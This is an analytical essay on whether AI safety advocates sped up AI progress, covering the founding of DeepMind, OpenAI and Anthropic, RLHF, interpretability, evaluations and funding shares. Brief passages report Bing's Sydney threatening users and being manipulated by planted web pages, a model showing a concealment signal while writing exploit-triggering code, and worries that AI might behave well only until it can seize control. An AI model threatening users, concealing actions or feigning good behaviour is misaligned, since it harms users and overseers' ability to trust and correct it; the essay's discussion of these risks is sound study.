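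The emails also show that Musk's quarrel with Page, the best-known story about how OpenAI began, didn't first prompt the plan. Metz and colleagues open with a party in July 2015 at which Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk called the insult "the last straw", and a few weeks later he had the dinner with Altman and several researchers that led to OpenAI. But Altman had sent his first email in May. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, before Google had bought DeepMind. On either date, it may have hardened Musk's views.

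An attempt to oversee DeepMind may also have helped OpenAI. DeepMind's founders had made Google promise an independent board to oversee their AGI work, and the board first met at SpaceX in August 2015. Musk and Reid Hoffman, who both became early backers of OpenAI, attended. Mallaby writes that they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard "to double-cross" Hassabis.

Musk alleges in his lawsuit that Altman exploited his fear of AI to win his support. Mallaby is skeptical of the OpenAI founders' claim to be more virtuous than Google, and points out that every early AI lab began with people saying that they mustn't destroy humanity. But even if Altman didn't believe the safety argument, it won Musk's support because Musk believed it.

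Some well-known members of the safety community opposed OpenAI, either from the start or later. *What just happened?* lists Scott Alexander's objection as one of the few public criticisms of AGI companies before ChatGPT. Alexander argued in December 2015 that giving everyone access to powerful AI would be dangerous if the technology advanced suddenly. Somebody forwarded his post to the founders, and Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. The criticism may have made OpenAI more secretive, but it didn't stop its work. Yudkowsky later blamed Musk's launch of OpenAI for destroying a growing spirit of cooperation.

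Safety advocates also supplied few of the first staff. Brockman did much of the recruiting, starting from a list of promising researchers that he got from Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer. Amodei was at the early discussions but didn't join until 2016, and Paul Christiano joined a year later.

Without the fear of AGI, OpenAI would most likely not have been founded in 2015. Musk would still have had his rivalry with Page, and he might have put money into AI at Tesla. But OpenAI began as a non-profit with no product, and it had to persuade researchers to turn down the technology companies. Sutskever has said that he refused offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him. Wanting to beat Google might have been enough to motivate Musk, but it's a poor explanation for why Sutskever left his job there.

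Without OpenAI, the same people would have worked elsewhere, which makes the delay harder to judge. Sutskever already believed in large networks. If he had stayed at Google, he would have had the transformer in 2017 and far more chips than OpenAI did, and he might have persuaded his managers to train a very large language model. That is a reason to lean towards the lower end of the earlier estimate, that a model like GPT-3 would have arrived between ten months and more than two years later without OpenAI.

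It is less clear how much of this is due to the safety community, narrowly defined. Altman's statement about Yudkowsky is the most direct evidence, but he made it seven years later and had a reason to tease him. The 2015 blog post is better evidence because Altman wrote it before OpenAI existed. It shows that he was reading the community's arguments and discussing them with its members, but not that he wouldn't have started a lab otherwise.

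### Anthropic and the break with Altman

Safety advocates were involved in nearly every part of Anthropic's founding. Dario Amodei had ties to effective altruism, and his sister and co-founder Daniela is married to Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to MIRI, led the first round of investment in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a large donor to effective altruist causes, led the next round. The careers charity 80,000 Hours recommended that engineers apply to work there.

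The press and Anthropic's founders disagree about why the founders left OpenAI. According to Metz and colleagues, Amodei thought that the 2019 deal with Microsoft was making OpenAI too commercial. Five people told them that he and other researchers had asked the board to push Altman out and had left when this failed. About 15 engineers and scientists then set up Anthropic.

Amodei gave a different account to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024. He denied that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or that they disliked commercialisation, since he had worked on selling GPT-3 himself. He said they had their own vision of how to develop AI carefully and honestly, and that it was more productive to leave and pursue it than to argue with someone else's. Hao's book puts more emphasis on the group's distrust of Altman himself.

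These accounts differ less than Amodei's denial suggests. He admitted to Fridman that there had been a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the Microsoft deal, and colleagues could easily have mistaken his objections to the terms for objections to the deal itself. None of the accounts has the group leaving because it wanted to stop building larger models. Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale as fast as possible but to delay releasing the results.

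If the people who left had cared less about safety, most of them would probably have stayed at OpenAI and kept improving its models. If they had left anyway but found no safety-minded donors, they could probably have raised money elsewhere, perhaps a year later. Cohere, founded by former Google researchers, got its first large investment from an ordinary venture capital firm in September 2021. Adept and Inflection, two other AI start-ups with well-known researchers, did the same in 2022. The team behind GPT-3 would have been at least as attractive to such investors, though they might have wanted a product sooner.

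Anthropic's existence depended more on its founders' convictions than on its first backers. Their split from OpenAI could have sped up or slowed AI progress, because it took experienced people away from the leading lab but also gave that lab a new competitor.

The clearest sign that the competition mattered comes from 2022. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude that spring and kept it back for safety research. The LessWrong *Book review*, drawing on Mallaby, says that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch its own chatbot. If that's right, Anthropic sped up ChatGPT's release even though it had not released a chatbot itself.

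The rumour may not have sped up the public release of a chatbot by much. OpenAI had shown GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August 2022, and by October Microsoft was adding the technology to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft announced the Bing chatbot in February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Without the rumour, the public would probably have gained access to a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology two or three months later than it did.

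### An earlier race or more worried leaders?

People who think safety advocates started the race can point to a chain of events. The Singularity Summit helped DeepMind find an investor, Hassabis alarmed Musk, Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to compete with DeepMind, and people who distrusted Altman founded Anthropic. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single team, like the Manhattan Project. Mallaby writes that the founding of OpenAI "represented the Fall" for people who shared that hope.

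Because each lab helped cause the next, the Summit's role in DeepMind's founding could have had a larger effect than anything DeepMind did itself, but that effect is also more uncertain. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that DeepMind would have started years late or not at all without the Summit, and a 50 percent chance that OpenAI would then not have been founded in 2015. The Summit then had only a 25 percent chance of being necessary for OpenAI by this route. If losing OpenAI would have delayed models like GPT-3 by ten months to two years, the expected acceleration from the Summit would be two and a half to six months. These percentages are invented, but nobody has much better estimates.

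Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced, because much of the book describes Musk and Altman starting one for reasons unrelated to China, the usual excuse. Both may be partly right. A single team was already unlikely by 2015, since Facebook, Baidu and Microsoft all had AI research groups, but their interest in AI didn't amount to a race to AGI. Even OpenAI's founding didn't start one immediately. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that DeepMind was "super chill" about its new rival until ChatGPT, when Hassabis told him "this is war".

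The kinder reading is that large companies were going to build powerful AI anyway, and that safety advocates got people who took the danger seriously into positions of power. Suleyman has defended DeepMind similarly, saying that the goal was to reduce the downsides rather than halt development. The sale to Google is good evidence for this view. Facebook offered the founders more money for themselves, but Google accepted two conditions that Mark Zuckerberg wouldn't, a ban on military use and independent oversight of AGI. Few other founders would probably have turned down a bigger payout over the governance of a technology that didn't exist yet.

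Without safety advocates, DeepMind probably wouldn't have existed in 2010, nor OpenAI in 2015, so the argument that the labs would have existed anyway is wrong for at least these two. The argument works better as a claim about who would have led the field instead. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, the strongest groups would probably have been Google's own researchers and Facebook's lab under Yann LeCun, who was unworried about AI risk. One can accept this and still believe that the race started earlier than it otherwise would have.

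The founders' concern also had less influence than they expected, because they didn't stay fully in control. Millicosm's *Book Review* notes that DeepMind's oversight board is gone and that the company now sells military technology to the government. At OpenAI, members of a board set up to put humanity ahead of profit forced Altman out in November 2023. Investors pressured them, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's founders gave the power to choose most of the company's directors to a separate trust whose members own no shares in it. It is hard to know whether this arrangement would survive a similar revolt.

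## Did research done in the name of safety make AI more capable?

The charge that safety research sped up AI rests mostly on one method, RLHF. People who feared losing control of AI did much of the work of applying it to language models, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT. Both sides accept this history but disagree about how much RLHF added and whether a cruder method would have worked almost as well.

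### How RLHF turns a text predictor into an assistant

After its first round of training, a language model predicts how a piece of text continues. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that usually does what the user asks.

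OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.

Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers that models had given to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The scores are meant to predict which of two answers a person would prefer:

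Chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores have even odds, and an answer that is one point ahead should win 73 percent of the time.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This needs no further human ratings, so OpenAI could repeat it many times. OpenAI also penalized the model for drifting too far from the supervised version, because optimizing too hard for the score produces answers that the reward model rates highly but people dislike.

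The method appealed to safety researchers partly because people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have written. That might help them supervise an AI more capable than they are, at least until it learns to produce answers that only look good.

### From video games to ChatGPT

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, cites several earlier attempts to train programs on human preferences. The team's contribution was to make the method work cheaply with deep neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. They estimated that 5,000 human judgements took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

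Christiano (2023) explained why he did this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He never expected plain RLHF to be enough for very capable AI, because the consequences of an AI's actions are hard to judge and the AI might behave well only until it could seize control. He hoped to fix this with methods such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI helpers to judge harder and harder work. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in what would go wrong later. He therefore wanted to get plain RLHF working first.

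Paul Christiano tried reinforcement learning from human feedback on a small language model in mid-2017, with poor results. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018 and finished its first language project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano's team improved the method until it seemed ready for commercial use, and some of its members went on to build InstructGPT.

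OpenAI was building GPT-2 and GPT-3 during the same years, and Dario Amodei defended the larger models partly on safety grounds. He told Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving agreed, and said his team had struggled to get small models to follow instructions, so they decided to make them stronger. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

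Christiano seems to have been the main opponent on the safety side. Mallaby's book lists him among those who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2. He later wrote that the best case against the safety researchers' record rested on their part in training language models, not on RLHF.

Christiano also admitted that he had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, when they actually needed models about a hundred times larger. So Amodei and Irving were right that this research needed much stronger models. But the research could also have waited until somebody else built them, which Christiano considers the most convincing argument that his early work achieved little.

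In his original post, Ngo also accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back even the 2020 paper on scaling laws. He withdrew the accusation after commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months. One commenter had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it at all.

The safety argument was weakest for WebGPT, a 2021 version of GPT-3 that could search the web. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, worked on it, and Ngo remembers him arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. This argument persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join him. But a commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team at the time says he told everyone involved that this was "obviously not a good theory of impact".

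WebGPT turned out to matter for its question-answering format. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. WebGPT had already been trained with RLHF, but its browsing was unreliable, and ChatGPT left it out. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

### The same steps at DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind went through the same sequence. Once Gopher was under way, Irving left further scaling to others and led work on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in September 2022. Raters compared Sparrow's answers and also tried to make it break specific rules, such as not pretending to be human. They succeeded 8 percent of the time. DeepMind presented this as alignment research, and Ngo says the work later mattered for Gemini, Google's commercial model. Demis Hassabis had doubted RLHF would work because it seemed too easy, but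 he later told Mallaby, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

Some people at DeepMind also argued on safety grounds that language models were a less dangerous route to AGI than the company's usual approach of training agents by reinforcement learning. Ngo doubts that they were sincere, because people who feared reinforcement learning would be unlikely to pioneer RLHF. But RLHF applies a small amount of reinforcement learning to a model that has learned nearly everything from human text, which is different from training an agent by trial and error from the start. Sam Marks still thinks language models were the safer route, and people can read much of the models' reasoning, which supports his view.

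Anthropic's first paper, in December 2021, proposed a general language assistant as "a laboratory for alignment". It argued that researchers had once had a good excuse for studying toy problems, because capable general AI didn't exist, but that large language models had removed the excuse. Ngo, following the blogger nostalgebraist, objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant in order to have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer. In a second paper, in April 2022, Anthropic trained the assistant with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. By the end of that year, it was replacing some of the human ratings with ratings from an AI that followed a written list of principles.

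Ngo complains that RLHF was supposed to be a first step at all three labs, but "this next thing never came". Marks still defends starting with RLHF, the simpler method. If researchers had gone straight to debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges, and it had worked, they couldn't have told whether the arguing had helped or only the human judgements had. That is a good reason to try RLHF as an experiment, but it doesn't explain why researchers worried about a race needed to polish it for commercial use.

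### How much did RLHF improve the models?

In the most quoted result from Ouyang and colleagues, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Human feedback seemed to improve answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did, and the reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent as much computation as training GPT-3.

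Ngo uses this result against Christiano, and wrongly adds in brackets that the GPT-3 in the comparison had already had supervised fine-tuning. The result compares a model trained with demonstrations, ratings and reinforcement learning to a model trained with none of them, so it can't show what reinforcement learning added to demonstrations alone.

Other comparisons in the paper can, because they all involve models of the full 175 billion parameters.

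| Opponent of InstructGPT | How often raters preferred InstructGPT | Equivalent lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt | 71% | 0.9 |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 73% | 1.0 |

The last column converts each percentage with the reward model's formula. On that scale, reinforcement learning accounted for about one point of the total gain of 1.7, and demonstrations accounted for the rest. A good prompt improved GPT-3 about as much as the demonstrations did. The division is rough, because human preferences don't necessarily add up this way, but it suggests that RLHF improved substantially on supervised training, though by far less than a hundredfold.

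Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told Ngo that the hundredfold figure was probably inflated because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please the kind of people who then graded it. Ouyang and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They hired a second group of contractors who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often. So the model hadn't just learned the quirks of the first 40 contractors. But the second group came from the same suppliers and did the same sort of paid work, so it might have shared the first group's weaknesses. One possible example from the paper is that InstructGPT, whose raters had been told to reward humility, learned to hedge on simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. Ngo conceded in the comments that correcting for the problem Barnes raised could bring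 the figure "a long way down".

It is also debatable whether a model that raters prefer is more capable. After RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original training back in narrowed the gap but didn't close it. InstructGPT was better at answering questions about code, but GPT-3 could often answer those too if the user worded the prompt carefully. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often when summarising or answering from a given text. RLHF mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. It sped up AI mainly by making models easier to sell, which brought in money and people.

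That was truer in 2022 than it is now. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also learn by reinforcement learning, often with an automatic check of the answer in place of a reward model, and they can solve problems that earlier models couldn't. The labs' RLHF teams had already built tools for this kind of training and learned how to run it on large models. DeepMind and others had a lot of experience with reinforcement learning, so reasoning models would probably have been developed without RLHF, though perhaps later. Christiano wrote his defence in January 2023, before anyone could weigh this effect.

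### Would good dialogues have been enough?

Christiano argues that RLHF had little to do with ChatGPT's success. He says the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and ChatGPT was the first easy way for most people to find out. He thinks the effect "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had trained the model only to imitate good dialogues. As evidence, he says he had seen only modest differences between OpenAI's earlier models text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF.

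Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought that enough good dialogues would have been much harder to produce. They would also have given OpenAI less control over what the model said, and embarrassing remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Another commenter had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive, but noticed an improvement on the day ChatGPT came out.

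Habryka is wrong that there was only one difference, since OpenAI had also improved the underlying model between 2020 and 2022. Christiano's comparison is also flawed, because OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly on the model's own answers that people had rated most highly. It had therefore learned from human ratings too, though without reinforcement learning. The comparison fairly tests the last step of RLHF, but not whether OpenAI could have managed with dialogues alone.

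The dispute then turned to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened several users in February 2023. Ngo and Habryka both thought Sydney showed what ChatGPT would be like without RLHF. Habryka called it "economically unviable", but he was relying on a guess by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen about Sydney's training, not on information from Microsoft. Christiano accepted that Microsoft had probably trained Sydney badly, and thought that good supervised training would have done much better. He noted that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. Users also provoked Sydney by planting web pages for it to find, which they couldn't do with ChatGPT because it couldn't search the web at the time.

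One commenter suggested that the two methods might produce similar good answers, but that RLHF is much better at preventing terrible ones. Companies care a lot about terrible answers when deciding whether to release a chatbot, so this would explain why Christiano saw modest differences and Habryka a decisive one. The InstructGPT paper gives this idea little support. The supervised model was the least toxic of those tested, though perhaps only because its answers were so short. But OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the paper is weak evidence of what RLHF can do when the aim is to avoid harm.

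Meta later produced evidence for both sides. In May 2023 its researchers fine-tuned a model called LIMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning, and raters judged its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's about two thirds of the time. Two months later, the Llama 2 paper reported that reinforcement learning had been highly effective and credited it with much of the model's writing skill. LIMA had the advantage of a newer underlying model, but it shows that a good chatbot was possible without RLHF.

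OpenAI could therefore probably have had a hit without RLHF, though the chatbot would have been somewhat worse and more likely to embarrass the company. How much that would have slowed AI is a separate dispute, but Christiano and Habryka both estimate ChatGPT's effect in weeks.

They also disagree about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano says Schulman would have, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3 did so well. Habryka answers that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have refused if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Habryka looked for a lab with no connection to Christiano that had built its own version, and by early 2023 had found none. Anthropic's staff came largely from OpenAI, and Sparrow wasn't independent either, since Irving led it.

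Habryka is right about large chatbots, but Ouyang and colleagues list other researchers who used human feedback as a reward for translation, dialogue and story writing between 2016 and 2020. Most of them had no obvious link to the safety community. Once language models were good enough to sell, somebody would probably have trained them with human feedback within a year or two.

### Interpretability and capability evaluations

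Interpretability research studies how neural networks work internally. It has contributed to capabilities, though probably much less than RLHF has. Anthropic's researchers found that transformers contain "induction heads", which detect a repeated pattern and continue it. In late 2022 a team led from Stanford used a test based on this finding to design H3, an alternative to the transformer, and a year later Mamba's designers used a similar test for their related system. By 2025 Nvidia was combining Mamba layers with transformer layers in its own language models. The finding helped engineers see what their alternatives lacked, but it was one idea among many in those designs.

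The safety benefits are more visible than they used to be. Commenters under Ngo's post point out that Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a whole section based on interpretability. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers found that a pattern associated with concealment became active inside Claude Mythos Preview as the model wrote a line of code that triggered an exploit. Another commenter replied that such methods mostly catch a model that is explicitly thinking about deception. He offered to bet $90 against $10 that people will later agree that no technique from this period came close to detecting deception reliably.

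Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, can help developers more directly. In August 2024, OpenAI's team for tracking catastrophic risks helped produce SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that people had checked. It was meant partly to help OpenAI notice when models could act on their own. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were advertising their scores on it. Engineers can use an accurate test to find out which version of a model is better, whatever the test's original purpose. But companies that sell coding tools had strong reasons to write good tests themselves, so this one may have saved them only some months of work.

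Many safety tests unintentionally measure general ability too. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study of such tests, found that scores on about half of those it examined correlated closely with general capability, according to a co-author's comment under Ngo's post. These included tests of how well a model matches human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. The correlation doesn't prove that working on these tests speeds up AI, but it does mean that a lab can raise its safety scores just by building a more capable model, and then describe the result as progress on safety.

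Ngo gives two current examples of alignment work that he thinks will advance capabilities. One is automating alignment research, because an AI that gets better at it will also get better at capabilities research. The other is scalable oversight, which tries to help people judge AI's work on tasks that are hard to check. He expects it to be good enough to produce training data for today's models but not to control much stronger ones. Marks, whose team works on scalable oversight, provides some evidence for the first half of that forecast. He says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his results also make models more commercially valuable, and publishing them would mean arguing with colleagues who want to win the commercial race. Keeping those results private stops rivals from using them, but Anthropic still gets the more valuable model.

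## How large was the safety community's share of the money, the people and the ideas?

In 2017 a charitable funder worried about AI risk provided about a third of OpenAI's spending. The same money was about 0.03 percent of what companies were investing in AI. Which figure is more useful depends on how easily OpenAI could have replaced the money.

### Money

The funder, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy (2017) offered general support instead, knowing that most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. It mainly wanted influence over OpenAI. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, and the published case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". The $30 million therefore belongs in a count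 of lab funding, even if the donor hoped it would improve safety.

| Date | Money | Share of the lab's funds | Share of AI investment at the time | Share of planned 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | One year of the grant to OpenAI, $10 million | About a third of the year's spending | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| May 2021 | Anthropic's first round, $124 million | Up to 100% of the round | Up to 0.13% | Up to 0.02% |
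| April 2022 | FTX's part of Anthropic's second round, $500 million | 86% of the round | 0.5% | 0.08% |

OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total expenses of roughly $30 million. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that companies invested between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI in 2016. Stanford HAI counted $93.5 billion of private AI investment in 2021 and $91.9 billion in 2022. In early 2026, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were planning roughly $650 billion of capital spending for the year, which is the figure used in the last column.

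These totals don't measure quite the same thing. McKinsey included large companies' internal spending, Stanford HAI did not, and some of the $650 billion is unrelated to AI. But even if the true totals were half as large, every share in the last two columns would be about 1 percent or less.

The spending of labs that were trying to build AGI is a denominator between these extremes. Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted a description like this. DeepMind spent about $442 million in 2017, so the grant was about 2 percent of the two labs' combined spending. That is probably the best figure for an argument about the race to AGI, because it excludes companies' spending on things like better advertising.

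The grant was also a large share of all donations to OpenAI's non-profit. TechStory, citing tax filings, puts these at $133.2 million through 2021, which fits OpenAI's (2024) statement that it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from others. Open Philanthropy's $30 million is 23 percent of the total. Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also feared AI, so the broad definition of the safety community includes his money, which raises the community's share to at least 51 percent. If donors had delivered the $1 billion that OpenAI announced at its founding, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 3 percent.

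Jaan Tallinn's contribution is harder to estimate. OpenAI (2018) listed him among its new donors without giving any sums. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round, but Anthropic (2021) didn't say how much each investor put in. Another investor in that round was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who doesn't obviously belong to the safety community, so the table gives only an upper limit on the community's contribution.

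Anthropic announced $580 million for its second funding round. According to filings in the bankruptcy of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, his companies supplied $500 million of it. A jury later convicted him of stealing his customers' money, some of which he had used for investments. Some of Anthropic's early capital may therefore have come from people who had never thought about AI risk. But Bankman-Fried decided where it went, so it makes sense to attribute the investment to him.

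The safety community's share of Anthropic's funding then fell quickly. Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023, and in February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion in one round, more than forty times its first two rounds combined.

A company's valuation is the wrong denominator for calculating the safety community's share. The $852 billion valuation of OpenAI reported by Daily Legal News (2026) is what investors think its future profits are worth, and it is more than anyone has spent on building its models.

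### Was the early money hard to replace?

Money was scarce at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy's grant arrived. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and The Verge quotes Sam Altman as saying they were running the organisation "on a shoestring" (*Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*). In 2018 OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million. If the grant arrived on schedule, it supplied about a fifth of the amount raised. Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, was another major donor.

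Ordinary investors were nervous too. According to Fortune (2026), the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla recalled that his first investment in OpenAI was twice as large as his firm's largest previous initial investment. He sent his own investors a letter of apology, the only one in twenty years.

Still, Khosla did invest, and when Musk withheld his money, Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Having done that once, Hoffman might well have provided another $10 million. Donations were also never going to be enough to fund OpenAI's plans. Its leaders had concluded in early 2017 that AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, and Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was more than seven times everything the non-profit received from donors.

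The grant could have mattered much more than its size suggests if it kept OpenAI going until Microsoft invested. Karen Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft, and that a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. The $30 million grant would have covered about a year of OpenAI's spending at its 2017 rate.

But a poorer OpenAI would have had other projects to cut. In 2018 it was also working on robotics and on a program that played the video game Dota. The first GPT model, which came out that June, needed only eight graphics processors for a month. OpenAI could have given up its robot hand and kept its language models, unless the people who built them had left because money was short.

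Some of this can be tested. OpenAI's monthly cash balances would indicate whether, without the grant, it would have run out of money before the Microsoft deal, and its budgets might show which projects it would have cut next. For Anthropic, the most useful evidence would be a list of the investors it turned away in 2021 and 2022. If others were waiting to invest on similar terms, Tallinn and FTX were easy to replace even though they supplied most of the money. Comparing labs that had safety-minded backers with labs that didn't is less promising, because there are few labs and they differ in too many other ways.

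### People

Ngo thinks that talent is a far bigger bottleneck than money in AI safety, and that money can't buy it. In an online discussion of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, one commenter thought the grant mattered much less than the labour of people with similar motives who joined the company.

Here, founders count as safety-motivated if they had publicly expressed concern about catastrophic risk from AI by the time they founded the lab. This is the broad definition with a date added. The date matters because some people, most famously Geoffrey Hinton, became worried only after doing the work in question.

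By this rule, Shane Legg is the only one of DeepMind's three founders who counts. OpenAI named eleven founders in December 2015, and only Altman and Musk had clearly said such things in public. Without the date cutoff, OpenAI's count would rise to at least four, because John Schulman co-wrote a paper on AI safety problems six months later and Ilya Sutskever started a team to control superintelligence in 2023. All seven of Anthropic's founders count, since they set it up as a safety company. That makes ten of the 21 founders.

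The figure for Anthropic is much lower if we count only people whose last job at OpenAI was clearly in safety. Only two of the seven qualify, Daniela Amodei and Chris Olah. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) describes Daniela Amodei as vice president of safety and policy, and Olah did interpretability research. Several of the others had spent their time making language models bigger.

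The safety community's share of lab staff was far smaller than its share of founders. Anthropic had around 40 employees when it announced its second round, OpenAI had 375 in January 2023, and DeepMind had more than a thousand. Even if all of Anthropic's employees are counted as members of the safety community, they made up only about 3 percent of the three labs' staff. Including the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind would raise the figure by a few points.

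The safety community's share of the wider AI field was smaller still. One survey found that about 22,400 people published at leading AI conferences in 2018. Even in 2025 there were only about 600 technical safety researchers, less than 3 percent of that number, and in 2018 there were far fewer.

Headcounts don't measure how much authority people had. According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. Hao writes that people then considered a few dozen chips large for a model, and that many of Amodei's colleagues doubted the plan or wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei was one employee, but he had a large say over the lab's computing power. The share of computing power that safety-motivated people controlled would be a better measure than headcount, but calculating it would require records that the labs haven't released.

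Even that measure would give Amodei too much credit or blame, because he needed other people's approval. By Hao's account, Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about large networks, Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Altman wanted the most ambitious option possible. Karnofsky also had a say over the lab's direction, because he sat on its board, which had four members after Musk left in February 2018.

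The shares of money and people also overlap. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, Amodei's future brother-in-law. The grant, the board seat and the research came partly from one small circle of friends, so adding the shares would count some influence twice.

Oliver Habryka has claimed that most of the AI safety talent in effective altruism now works at Anthropic. Ngo hasn't tried to check this but thinks it's roughly right. If so, the size of the safety community depends more on whether people building Claude count as members than on anything that happens at the field's charities.

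### Ideas

Author lists show roughly who contributed to major papers. For five papers on language models, the table counts how many authors had joined Anthropic by the end of 2021. Joining that early is an imperfect sign of concern about AI risk, but anyone can check it.

| Paper | Year | Authors | At Anthropic by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 2017 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 4 | 0 |
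| GPT-2 | 2019 | 6 | 1 |
| Scaling laws | 2020 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | 8 |

The people who later founded or joined Anthropic had no part in the two papers that supplied the basic design, but they were heavily involved in making it bigger. They also had the most prominent places on the later papers, including the first four names and the last on the scaling laws paper. This count leaves out safety-minded authors who stayed at OpenAI or went elsewhere, and it may include people who joined Anthropic to work with colleagues they liked rather than out of concern for safety.

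Citation counts are less informative. The transformer paper has well over 100,000 citations and the 2017 paper by Christiano and his colleagues that led to RLHF has several thousand, but the first isn't necessarily tens of times more important to the pace of AI. Researchers cite the transformer paper even when they use a transformer to study proteins, and they often cite a famous paper out of habit. Citation counts also don't measure how long the field would have waited for someone else to have the same idea.

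Citation counts miss some of the most influential arguments because they were never published. Examples include Amodei's document about the "big blob of compute" and "Language Is Enough", a paper that Geoffrey Irving wrote at OpenAI and reproduced for his new colleagues at DeepMind. Demis Hassabis believed that language had limited value without experience of the physical world. Irving answered that people have that experience and that their writing contains what they learned from it. His argument helped turn DeepMind towards language models.

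Studies of algorithmic progress measure how much computation a new method saves, which is closer to what matters. By this measure, the safety community contributed very little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains to Google's transformer and to a better balance between a model's size and its training data, which a DeepMind team found in 2022. That team's members were not known mainly for safety work.

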